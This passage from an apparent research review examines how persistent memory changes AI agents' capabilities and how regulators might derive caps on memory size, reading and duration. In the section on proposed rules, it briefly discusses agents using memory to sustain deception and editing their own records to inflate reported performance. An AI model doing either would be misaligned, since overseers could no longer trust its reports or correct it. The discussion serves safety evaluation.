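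MIRIX-2.0 did well on tests of both recall and skill, but its results provide little evidence about whether one leads to the other, because separate parts of the system produced them. For recall, it uses an index that links people, events and dates to the original records, which raised its LongMemEval-S score from 58.8% to 70.0%. For skills, it uses written procedures, which it searches without using that index.

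### Do recall scores predict skill gains?

*Harness the Memory* allows a rough answer. It reports scores for eight methods that store experience outside the model's weights, both on LoCoMo and on two tests of skill, ALFWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard (a set of 148 programming tasks). For each model, the table below compares the methods' ranking on LoCoMo with their ranking on each skill test. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The score without memory is the same for every method, so ranking the methods by success also ranks them by gain.

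| Model | LoCoMo and ALFWorld | LoCoMo and BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.21 | 0.27 |

All six figures are too close to zero to be statistically significant. With only eight methods, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to meet the usual threshold, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Some methods ranked very differently on LoCoMo and ALFWorld. With Qwen3-8B, a method that groups past text into episodes and retrieves only the matching ones came last on LoCoMo and first on ALFWorld. The graph method came first on LoCoMo with all three models, but with Gemma it came last on ALFWorld, scoring 4.5% compared with 7.5% without memory.

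The rank correlation between question scores and success on tool tasks is higher in PraxisMemBench, at 0.51 across 14 systems, which is just below the significance threshold for that number of systems. It falls to 0.39 if PraxisMem is excluded, which Qin and colleagues trained specifically to manage this kind of memory. Some correlation is expected, since most of the tasks require facts about the user as well as a procedure.

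*Harness the Memory* takes its recall scores from memories of conversations and its skill scores from memories of task attempts, so it never gives both tests to the same store. PraxisMemBench uses the same histories for both tests, but the users supply the procedures. A better study would have twenty or more memory systems learn from the same series of tasks, then test each system's recall of those tasks and its performance on new ones, with a reset run for comparison. Until someone runs such a study, recall scores are poor evidence of whether an agent has learned a skill.

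### What recall tests are good for

Recall tests take little effort to run. Once a conversation and its reference answers exist, a small model can judge thousands of answers, which makes it practical to repeat runs and test many memory store sizes. By contrast, each of MemoryArena's mathematics and physics tasks took experts eight to ten hours to prepare.

Recall tests can also locate faults. If an agent fails a practical task, the cause could be its notes, its search, its reasoning or its execution. Asking it for the relevant fact narrows down the cause, especially if the test also records what the search returned. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that checks on the memory store can reveal errors that don't affect the agent's results until enough of them accumulate.

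Some tasks depend on facts, such as which closed drawer contains the object or how large a refund a customer agreed to. For such tasks, failing a recall test is a strong sign that the agent will fail the task too.

Recall alone is a poor basis for ranking memory systems. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that a benchmark that tests only recall of facts from conversation will favour systems built for that use and neglect those designed for work such as coding or web navigation.

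### What a skill test needs

To detect learning, a test needs tasks with a shared structure that the model didn't learn in training. *ContinualSkillBench* takes its tasks from existing public datasets, so models may have seen some of them. A reset run accounts for that knowledge, but the knowledge still leaves less room for improvement. Invented rules, private data or deliberately obscure names, as in the database task, make prior knowledge less useful.

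The final tasks should be ones the agent hasn't practised. The experimenter should freeze the store before testing, as MIRIX-2.0 did, so that the agent can't keep learning during the test. Stating the required answer format in both the stateful and reset runs would keep the agent from raising its score merely by discovering what the grader accepts.

Researchers should also report separate gains for repeated tasks, variants and new tasks, because different memories help with each. The database example shows how.

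| Type of task | Example | Memory that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same question about the product reviews | The answer |
| Variant | A different question about the same reviews | The fact that g2 means electronics |
| New task | A question about an unfamiliar hospital database | A method for exploring databases |

If an agent gains 0.30 on repeats, 0.15 on variants and nothing on new tasks, it has learned about one database. A single average of 0.15 would hide that, and the average would rise if the test included more repeats.

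*CLIN* (2023) was early to report separate results of this kind, for an agent that performs simple science experiments in a text-based world. When the agent repeated the same task in the same environment, it beat Reflexion, an earlier method of learning from mistakes, by 23 points. Memory from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 on new tasks. Continuing to update that memory added another 17 points in the new environments and 7 on the new tasks. Most of the improvement in new environments therefore came from experience gained there, while most of the improvement on new tasks came from memory of earlier ones.

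## Evidence from developers' reports and long-running agents

Most of the experiments described so far use short series of tasks, and many use small or older models. AI developers can test their newest models over thousands of steps, and some have published the results. Their reports suggest that stronger models may benefit more from the same memory facility, but they also contain evidence against this.

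### A threefold difference in Slay the Spire

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that file-based memory had improved the model's play in Slay the Spire three times more than Claude Opus 4.8's. In this card game, the player builds a deck while fighting through a series of acts, and has to start again after a defeat. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times more often, though this may be because it plays better in general, regardless of memory.

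The text of the announcement gives no scores for either model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists no Slay the Spire or memory test. Very different results could produce the same ratio, as these invented scores out of 100 show.

| Possible meaning | Opus 4.8, without → with memory | Fable 5, without → with memory | Gains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gains | 20 → 21 | 40 → 43 | 1 and 3 |
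| Large gains | 20 → 40 | 20 → 80 | 20 and 60 |
| Increases of 10% and 30% | 20 → 22 | 60 → 78 | 2 and 18 |

In the first row, memory barely helps either model, so the ratio of their gains is very unstable. If Opus 4.8's true gain could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points, Fable 5's gain of 3 points could be 1.5 or more times as large, with no upper limit. In the third row, Fable 5's gain in points is nine times Opus 4.8's, but its percentage increase is only three times as large.

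Even with the scores, the cause would be unclear. Fable 5 may write better notes or use them better. It may also have more to write about, because a player who survives longer meets more enemies and cards.

An independent project, AgenticSTS, does give results for the game's sequel. Its agent won 3 of 10 games without any memory layers and 6 of 10 with a library of tactical skills, according to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*. If the library made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 37% of the time. The skills worked equally well whether people wrote them or the software generated them from templates, so the result partly reflects supplied advice rather than experience.

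### Ten files and 413 files

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, including the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges by defeating gym leaders. Two models each received a folder they could write in freely. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes what they had after about 10,000 steps.

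| Model | Files | Characters of notes | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | Nearly 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | About 43,000 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often created a new file for each battle, item or character. Many of these notes soon went out of date, and at one point the model spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out, and left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money or position.

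This example illustrates why the size of a store is a poor guide to its value, but it doesn't measure what either store contributed. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that there was only one run per model. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model and might have earned four badges with Sonnet 3.7's notes, or with none. Running each model once more without memory would have given a rough estimate of how much its memory helped, and swapping the folders would have helped to separate the quality of the notes from the ability of the model.

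A second Pokémon experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of memory, because it uses the same folder of notes before and after a correction. Claude had to cross the Mt. Moon cave system from west to east. It had wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed. With this note, it fell from the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never reached the city beyond the cave.

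The researchers then ran a process they call dreaming, in which the model rereads its records between sessions and revises its notes. The model compared the note with the word-for-word log, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected notes, it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. Qubit describes one run of each kind, so luck may have played a part, but the repeated fall closely matches the mistake in the note.

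Dreaming can also build new material. In another of Anthropic's tests, it turned about 350,000 company documents into a wiki of linked pages. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, increasing the dreaming sessions from 2 to 128 raised the share of grading criteria met on 25 questions from 13% to 48%. But 박 (2026) reports in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that search alone met 53% of the criteria, and the wiki and search together met 61%. The wiki therefore added 8 points to search alone, much less than the 35-point rise from extra dreaming sessions. Dreaming built the wiki from supplied documents, so the test measures how well an agent organises information more than what it learns from doing tasks.

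### A chemistry agent's store

In *Magnolia*, Jiang, Navet and colleagues (2026) studied memory in scientific work that would have gone ahead anyway. Magnolia is an agent that sets up and analyses chemistry simulations. After each session, a language model extracts lessons from the logs and conversation. A lesson joins the project's confirmed memory when a researcher approves it, or automatically if it recurs in separate sessions with high confidence and no conflict. Researchers can turn a confirmed lesson into a rule, which the agent loads at the start of every session. Over four projects, the agent logged 317 runs and accumulated 116 confirmed lessons and four rules.

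The researchers first examined the largest store, which held 466 entries from a project on docking, or predicting how molecules fit together. Of the first fifty entries, 34% recorded operational errors, such as failed jobs, and 12% recorded scientific findings or methods that worked. The share of findings and successful methods later rose to between 26% and 42%.

We would expect that pattern from an agent that fixes its practical problems and moves on to chemistry. However, the store contains only what the agent recorded, so it does not show which mistakes the agent avoided. None of the four kinds of error covered by a rule appeared in the store again after the rule was introduced, while 19 of the 24 kinds without a rule did reappear. But the researchers had written rules for mistakes they already knew how to solve. The most common error without a rule, failed file transfers, came from an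 unstable network, which a rule could not have fixed.

The store also documents a failure. One day after the project had settled how much computer memory its jobs needed, a batch was submitted without that setting and crashed within minutes. Inspecting the store would confirm that it contained the lesson, but wouldn't reveal that the agent would fail to receive it when needed.

### Four tasks replayed

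Jiang and colleagues therefore replayed four tasks from their projects with the memory system on and off, using two models, DeepSeek v4.1-flash and Kimi K2.7. In a third condition, they pasted the necessary facts into the prompt. The table combines the results from both models.

| Task | Memory off | Memory on | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings for a docking job (10 checks) | 1 to 4 | 10 | 10 |
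| Procedure for docking molecules that bond to a protein (13 items) | 0 or 1 | 12 or 13 | 13 |
| The project's conventions for the bonded molecules | 0 of 4 runs passed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Which part of a molecule may move | 1 of 8 runs passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The last column shows that the models were capable of the tasks and lacked only information. In every run of the third task without memory, for example, the model wrote chemically correct structures but missed choices that the researchers had made for this project and that it could not have worked out from knowledge of chemistry.

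These are large effects, but the researchers took the answer keys from the store itself. The replays therefore test whether an agent can find and apply what the project recorded, not whether memory makes it better at chemistry the project hasn't covered. Pasting in the facts worked at least as well as the whole memory system, and Jiang and colleagues accept that a handwritten notes file would probably have been enough at this scale. Switching memory off also removed the rules and the handover from the previous session, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

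The replays also showed an error spreading from the store. An earlier version of the procedure for the second task contained an outdated setting, and agents with memory reproduced it, scoring 11 or 12 out of 13. After the researchers corrected the entry, the agents got that setting right, with no change to the model. Kimi still missed one item, a fixed random seed, which the store had never contained. An agent with a faulty store can thus score far above an agent without memory while repeating the same mistake in every run, and an average gain would not reveal the mistake.

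### Memory released with other features

Developers often introduce memory as part of a larger product, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced its memory tool together with context editing, a feature that removes old tool results from the context window. Hisokawa (2025), in *Anthropic Enhances Claude Platform with Advanced Context Management Tools*, reports that in an internal test on search tasks, the two features together improved performance by 39% over the baseline, and context editing alone by 29%.

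If the baseline is 100, the agent scored 129 with context editing alone and 139 with editing and memory. Adding memory to editing raised performance by 10 points, or about 8%. There is no figure for memory without editing. That gain could be smaller than 10 points, because notes are most useful when the agent is about to lose the original text, or larger, because the two features may partly replace each other.

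Snowflake's *ArcticMem* (2026) reports that memory raised the pass rate of the company's coding agent from 47% to 73% on seven internal tasks. Five tasks improved, and the other two stayed level or got slightly worse. On one task the rate rose from 33% to 87%, which accounts for about 30% of the total improvement if the tasks count equally. The system stores lessons from successful sessions and also indexes human-written documents, such as coding standards. Some of the gain may come from finding those documents rather than from lessons the agent learned.

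Meta's researchers added a second agent that watches the first during a long task and reminds it of things it seems to have forgotten. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* reports higher scores on two benchmarks. The second agent adds reasoning as well as a memory bank, so this comparison also needs an equal-compute baseline.

### Does a stronger model gain more?

Two findings suggest why a stronger model might get more from the same folder. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on the database questions from *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 saved untested guesses, while Opus 5 saved verified rules, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls. Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, finds that weaker models tend to answer immediately from what is already in their context, whereas stronger ones first look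 up information when they need it.

But a strong model won't necessarily use its memory. Letta also observes that more opinionated models may override stored rules. Fable 5's system card describes a case in which the model risked disrupting a meeting because it hadn't checked its memory, which contained a solution.

The clearest figures suggest the opposite of the Slay the Spire results. In the same database tests, every question started a new session, and only the files in a memory folder carried over. After each answer, the agent saw the correct solution and could update its notes. The average scores come from 박, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

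| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | About 0.82 | About 0.26 | About 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

Opus 5.5 had the highest score in both conditions and the smallest gain. Opus 5 gained about 40% more in absolute terms because it did worse without notes. With notes, all three models scored within 0.02 of one another, so they may have been close to the practical maximum for this task. If so, the gain mainly measures how poorly each model did without notes.

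Earlier results fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues' bug-fixing memory helped weaker models but hurt stronger ones. Skill-Pro's Mastermind procedures helped a 9-billion-parameter model far more than a 70-billion-parameter one.

The disagreement is easier to understand if the gain is split into two factors:

gain = (maximum score − score without memory) × normalised gain

A stronger model usually has less room for improvement, but it may achieve more of the possible improvement because it writes and uses notes better. Suppose a weak model scores 0.2 without memory and achieves 10% of the possible improvement, a medium one scores 0.5 and achieves 60%, and a strong one scores 0.9 and achieves 80%. Their gains are 0.08, 0.30 and 0.08. Memory helps the medium model most, so an experimenter who tested only two of the three could report that the gain rises, falls or stays the same as models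 get stronger.

The database results may include both sides of such a curve. In Asawa and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad achieved only 11% of the possible improvement on this task, well below the three newer models in Anthropic's test, though the comparison is loose because the agent software differed. Slay the Spire may lie on the rising side, since it is a hard game in which a model can improve for a long time before its score reaches a ceiling. Magnolia's first three replays show a third pattern, in which both models went from very low scores to perfect or nearly perfect ones because a project's arbitrary choices are equally unknown to every model.

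Instructions also affect the comparison. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, notes that in Anthropic's experiments stronger models often did better with broad goals, while older ones sometimes needed to be told to read their notes and test their assumptions. One older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 with more explicit instructions. This 0.277 gain is larger than any gain from memory in the table above. A test that gives every model the same brief instructions may therefore underestimate how much memory could help older models.

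The most useful form of memory may also depend on the model. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) reports that letting an agent search its own raw logs works better the more capable the model is, and that adding dreaming doesn't help strong models further. These results come from memory benchmarks, not long games. Kumar's company, Hatchery, develops agent technology. In Anthropic's Pokémon run, however, dreaming enabled the agent to reach the next city instead of getting stuck. The two findings are compatible if dreaming helped there mainly by sending the model back to its log.

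To test whether memory is worth more to a stronger model, an experimenter has to compare two gains:

[P(strong, memory) − P(strong, no memory)] − [P(weak, memory) − P(weak, no memory)]

Measuring the difference between the two gains takes many runs. If each run is won or lost and about half are won, the standard error of this difference is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of runs in each of the four conditions. By the usual rule, an experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With ten runs per condition, the standard error is 0.32, so the experiment could detect only a difference of about 0.9. With 100 runs per condition, it could detect a difference of 0.28.

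The experiment should test each model twice, once with its own notes and once with a shared set. If the stronger model gains more than the weaker one only when each uses its own notes, its advantage comes from what it writes down, and a weaker model might get much of the same benefit by inheriting those notes. If the stronger model also gains more from the shared notes, its advantage comes at least partly from how it uses them, and an existing store of notes could become more valuable when a developer replaces the model that reads it with a stronger one.

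## From a measured contribution to a limit on memory

If notes become more valuable as models improve, a developer or regulator may want to limit how much an agent can remember. Several researchers have proposed rules for agents' memory, but none specifies a maximum number of tokens, an expiry period in days or an interval between resets.

### What researchers have proposed

DeChant warns that memory of past events could help an agent deceive people, because a long deception requires keeping track of what it has done and what it has told them. He proposes four principles:

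- People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- Users should be able to detach them from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them once they exist.

The last principle is meant to stop an agent from improving its reported performance by changing its own record. Many current agents violate it, including any that revise their notes with Anthropic's memory tool or by dreaming. A plain history of earlier tasks would comply.

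DeChant also argues that an agent's memories are easier to withhold than other information, because its own history isn't widely available. Public facts are harder to withhold, since methods for removing knowledge from a model's weights are unreliable and an agent with internet access can look the facts up. This argument is stronger for facts than for skills, since a rule that an agent learned from experience may also appear in a public manual. DeChant asks how limits on memory would differ from limits on computing power or model size, but leaves the question open.

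Other proposals treat memory mainly as a matter of security and record-keeping. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend giving every entry a recorded source and a time limit, and letting people revoke it. Their default is "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence". To check these controls, they would measure how often planted content spreads between sessions and how often an attacker can extract sensitive memories, neither of which measures capability. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) calls for memory software that supports rules on retention, expiry and deletion. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* covers disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that is no longer needed.

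In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose limiting memory by subject. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI assistant to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Their system, FENCE, lets users choose categories and keeps conversations in those categories out of memory. The assistant can still use the information in the current conversation. FENCE is meant to protect privacy, so the study doesn't measure what the excluded material would have added to the assistant's abilities.

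The proposal closest to a limit on capability comes from Subramani, Arike and colleagues. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), they distinguish bounded from unbounded updates. With unbounded updates, an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. They hope companies won't release such agents to the general public. They also note that a developer can remove text memories if an agent's behaviour has changed too much, but they don't specify a threshold.

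### Deriving a cap

To turn such a principle into a number, someone has to choose a capability of concern and a skill test for it, then decide what score is too high. That decision is a judgement about risk, which no experiment on memory can supply. The highest acceptable gain follows from it:

acceptable gain = highest acceptable score − score without memory

The experimenter then measures the gain at several store sizes, using the best memory methods known, and sets the cap at the size where the upper confidence limit on the gain reaches the acceptable gain.

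The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent is tested on breaking into simulated computer networks, and the highest acceptable score is 0.45. It scores 0.30 without memory, so memory may add at most 0.15.

| Size limit (tokens) | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 8,000 | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
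| 16,000 | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.20 |

The upper limit reaches 0.15 between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, at about 5,000 if the gain rises by the same amount with each doubling of memory. A cautious regulator might choose 4,000, the largest tested size at which the upper limit is still below the threshold. The average gain reaches 0.15 at about 12,700 tokens, but at that size the true gain is roughly as likely to be above the threshold as below it.

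Better evidence can justify a higher cap. With about four times as many independent observations, the intervals would be half as wide, and their upper limit at 8,000 tokens would be 0.15. A developer who wants a larger store therefore has a reason to collect more observations.

If the upper limit stays below the threshold even with unlimited storage, this test gives no reason for a cap. If it is above the threshold at the smallest size tested, the experimenter has to test smaller stores and may find that none is small enough. If the curve rises above the threshold and later falls, the cap should be set at the first crossing, because an agent allowed a larger store can choose to use only part of it.

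### Better methods than the experimenter's

The confidence interval covers chance variation in the experiment, but not the possibility that someone will find a better way to use the same store. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that, for this reason, any measurement of a dangerous capability is a lower bound. They reviewed improvements that developers add after a model's initial training, such as tools, prompts and agent software. Any extra training these needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the model's developer could produce them.

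Even a small change to a prompt can affect an agent's scores. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two nearly identical prompts for the same agent. One produced higher average scores than the other in all four configurations of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, though it also used more tokens and made little difference on command-line tasks. An experimenter who had tried only the other prompt would have underestimated the agent on ARC-AGI-3 and the mazes.

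The response to this problem is strong elicitation, which means working hard to get the best performance a system can give. For a memory cap, this includes trying several memory methods, adapting the instructions to each model and, where possible, training the agent to work within the limit. The reset run needs the same effort, because an agent with poor instructions will score too low there and make the gain look too large. Because the danger lies in what the agent can do, the experimenter should also compare the stateful score itself with the highest acceptable score.

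Strong elicitation can't include methods that nobody has invented yet, so Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability that causes concern. For example, they cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and met a threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. In the illustrative example, a buffer of 0.04 would lower the acceptable gain to 0.11 and the cap to 2,000 tokens.

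The size of the buffer is hard to justify. Davidson and colleagues suggest tracking how fast such improvements accumulate. An experimenter could rerun the same model and tasks each year with that year's best memory methods. If the gain at a given memory size had been rising by 0.04 a year, a buffer of 0.04 would cover about one more year at the same pace, but not a sudden advance.

### The next model

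A new model can change both the acceptable gain and the curve of gain against memory size. Suppose the next model scores 0.40 without memory on the network test. The acceptable gain falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and if the curve stays the same, the upper limit on the gain exceeds 0.05 even at 1,000 tokens. If the model scores above 0.45 without memory, no memory cap can bring its score down to an acceptable level.

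The curve will probably change, and it could move either way. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) finds that adding hand-designed structure to a capable coding agent often makes it worse, and suggests that further training has already taught such models what the structure used to provide. Davidson and colleagues, however, report that larger models often benefit more from improvements of this kind, and Anthropic's Slay the Spire result suggests the same for memory.

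The answer is to measure again after every upgrade or change of memory method, though even that may not be often enough. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a conventional evaluation applies to a fixed snapshot of a system and remains valid until the next update. An agent that saves notes is updated continually, so the tested snapshot may soon be out of date.

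A developer also can't easily test months of memory before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a developer may be able to generate an artificial store of the right size, but would find it much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Testing deployed agents at regular intervals avoids this problem but takes a lot of resources. Testing a random sample of their stores would take fewer, but the sample would have to be large enough to include unusual ones.

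### Small stores with large effects

One short rule can guide any number of decisions, so an average gain for stores of 4,000 tokens may also hide large differences between them. Suppose gains at this size are normally distributed with a mean of 0.10, as in the example, and a standard deviation of 0.05 between stores. About 16% of stores would then add more than 0.15, even though the upper confidence limit for the average is 0.14. More runs would make the average more precise but would not change this share.

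A cap meant to cover nearly every agent therefore has to be based on an upper limit for, say, the 99th percentile of stores. In this example, the 99th percentile at 4,000 tokens is about 0.22, well above the threshold, so the cap would have to be much lower than one based on the average. Estimating the 99th percentile also requires far more stores than estimating an average, because only one store in a hundred is above it.

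The same problem arises across tasks. A store could add nothing to nine tasks and raise the success rate on the tenth from 0 to 1, for an average gain of 0.10. If the tenth task is the dangerous one, the average is the wrong figure to limit, so each task of concern needs its own threshold.

The limit on memory can be based on skill tests instead of token counts. An evaluator can copy an agent's store, give it to a fresh agent and measure the gain directly. The rule then limits how much a store may add to the score, whatever its length, and the token cap becomes a rough screen between tests. DeChant's principle of detachable memory would make such testing practical, and interpretable memories would help the evaluator find the entry responsible for a large gain. The weakness is that a skill test covers only the capabilities somebody thought to test, so it would miss an entry that helps with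 something else.

### State outside the capped store

A cap applies to a particular store, but an agent may keep information in several places. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026) lists five components that can change lastingly during use: the model's weights, its context window, its memory banks, the surrounding software and its tools. Ding and colleagues add records that designers don't usually call memory, including lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, login credentials, conditions that trigger an action, and information that several agents share. Some of these contribute without teaching the agent anything. A saved credential, for example, may let it complete a task it would otherwise fail.

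The reply is an inventory of everything that persists, followed by a measurement of what the rest contributes. The experimenter runs the agent with only the capped store emptied, and again with all saved state removed:

contribution of other state = score with the capped store emptied − score with everything removed

If these scores are 0.36 and 0.30, other state adds 0.06, which leaves only 0.09 of the acceptable gain for the capped store. This assumes that the two contributions are additive, which the experimenter can check by testing them together. The experimenter can also use the transplant into a fresh agent, described earlier, to check whether the inventory missed anything.

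Researchers have written more about building memory than about this kind of accounting. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that the literature focuses more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or giving it up.

### Memory in units of training compute

DeChant's question about how limits on memory compare with limits on computing power needs a common unit. Davidson and colleagues introduced one in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation used to train a model to get the same improvement that some addition provides. They calculate it in four steps:

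1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure its score with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that would produce the second score without the addition.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Their closest example to memory is a system that retrieves passages from a large text database while predicting the next word. On one dataset, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval did better than a model with 7.5 billion parameters and no retrieval. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about 43 times as much computation, which gives a CEG of at least 43. The estimates were 8 and 17 on another dataset, and retrieval made almost no difference on two more. Developers supplied the text in the database, so these figures don't measure the value of an agent's own experience.

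When no larger model has exactly the right score, the researchers assume that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. If r times the computation raises the score by d, then

CEG = r^(gain / d)

In the illustrative example, suppose ten times the training computation would raise the agent's score without memory from 0.30 to 0.50. A store of 4,000 tokens adds 0.10, so its CEG is 10^(0.10/0.20), or about 3.2. On this test, the notes raise the score about as much as tripling the training computation would. This estimate would help a regulator who already supervises models above a certain amount of training computation and wants to know whether memory could move a smaller model into the same range.

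The estimate is very sensitive to d. For one agent program, Davidson and colleagues calculated a CEG of about 400 from a 39-point gain and a 15-point difference between two models, and called the result very uncertain. With a 12-point difference, the same formula gives about 1,800. A CEG may also be high because more training barely helps with the task, rather than because the addition helps a lot.

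The CEG suits learned skills better than private facts. No amount of training would teach a model what refund a customer agreed to last week, so the value of remembering it can't be expressed in training computation. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about agent software, which lets models do tasks that no model can do alone, and they suggest comparing different agent programs instead. For memory, this would mean giving a smaller and a larger model the same software and adding notes only to the smaller one.

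Scale causes another difficulty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the CEG as a function of training computation, so each measurement applies only at its own scale. It also defines the gain as the computation an improvement saves, whereas Davidson and colleagues define it as the extra computation needed to match the improvement. The two definitions give different numbers when the gain changes with scale. Ideally, the comparison would also use models from one family, each trained as efficiently as possible, but few people outside the large developers have access to such a set.

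Even a reliable CEG applies only to the test used to measure it, because a store of notes may help with one task, whereas more training tends to improve a model at many. Memory's CEG probably can't be multiplied by the CEGs of other additions, since Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several additions help with the same task. A regulator can use CEG for rough comparisons but should base the cap on the test score.

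### Caps on size, reading and duration

The procedure for deriving a cap also works for limits on the read budget or on how long an agent keeps its memory, but each needs a different experiment.

| Cap | What the experimenter varies | What stays at its highest permitted value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tokens or bytes stored | Read budget, amount of experience | Stores of the same size differ greatly in value |
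| Read budget | Stored text read per task | Store size, amount of experience | Deciding what counts as reading |
| Duration | Time or tasks since the last reset | Store size, read budget | Long runs, and the speed of relearning |

A size curve is safe to use only if the agent could read as much from memory in the experiment as it can in deployment. Under the proposed scaling formula, a small read budget can make a large store look harmless. The agents also need enough experience to fill the store with useful material, or the experiment will measure their lack of experience instead of the effect of the limit.

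Read budgets take the least work to study of the three, because an experimenter can test one finished store with several budgets, whereas a size cap calls for a new store written under each limit. If another model condenses the search results before the agent sees them, the text entering the agent's context window is shorter than the text that influenced the agent. Whoever sets a read budget therefore has to specify whether it covers everything the system retrieves, and whether it applies to one search or a whole task. A read budget also leaves the store intact, so the store's full value becomes available as soon as a developer raises the budget.

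To set a cap on how long memory can persist, evaluators need to measure how the gain from memory changes with time since the last reset. The cap should limit the peak gain, which occurs just before the next reset. Suppose an agent's gain grows by 0.02 per day. With weekly resets, the gain averages 0.07 over the week but reaches 0.14 at the end, so reporting only the average would understate the peak gain by half.

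Days are also a poor measure of experience. If the agent does 50 tasks a day in the experiment and 500 a day in use, one week of use provides as much experience as ten weeks of the experiment, so the experimenter should plot the curve against tasks as well as days. If individual entries expire instead of the whole store, the experimenter has to test the agent after the deletions, because an earlier summary may preserve the lesson of a deleted record.
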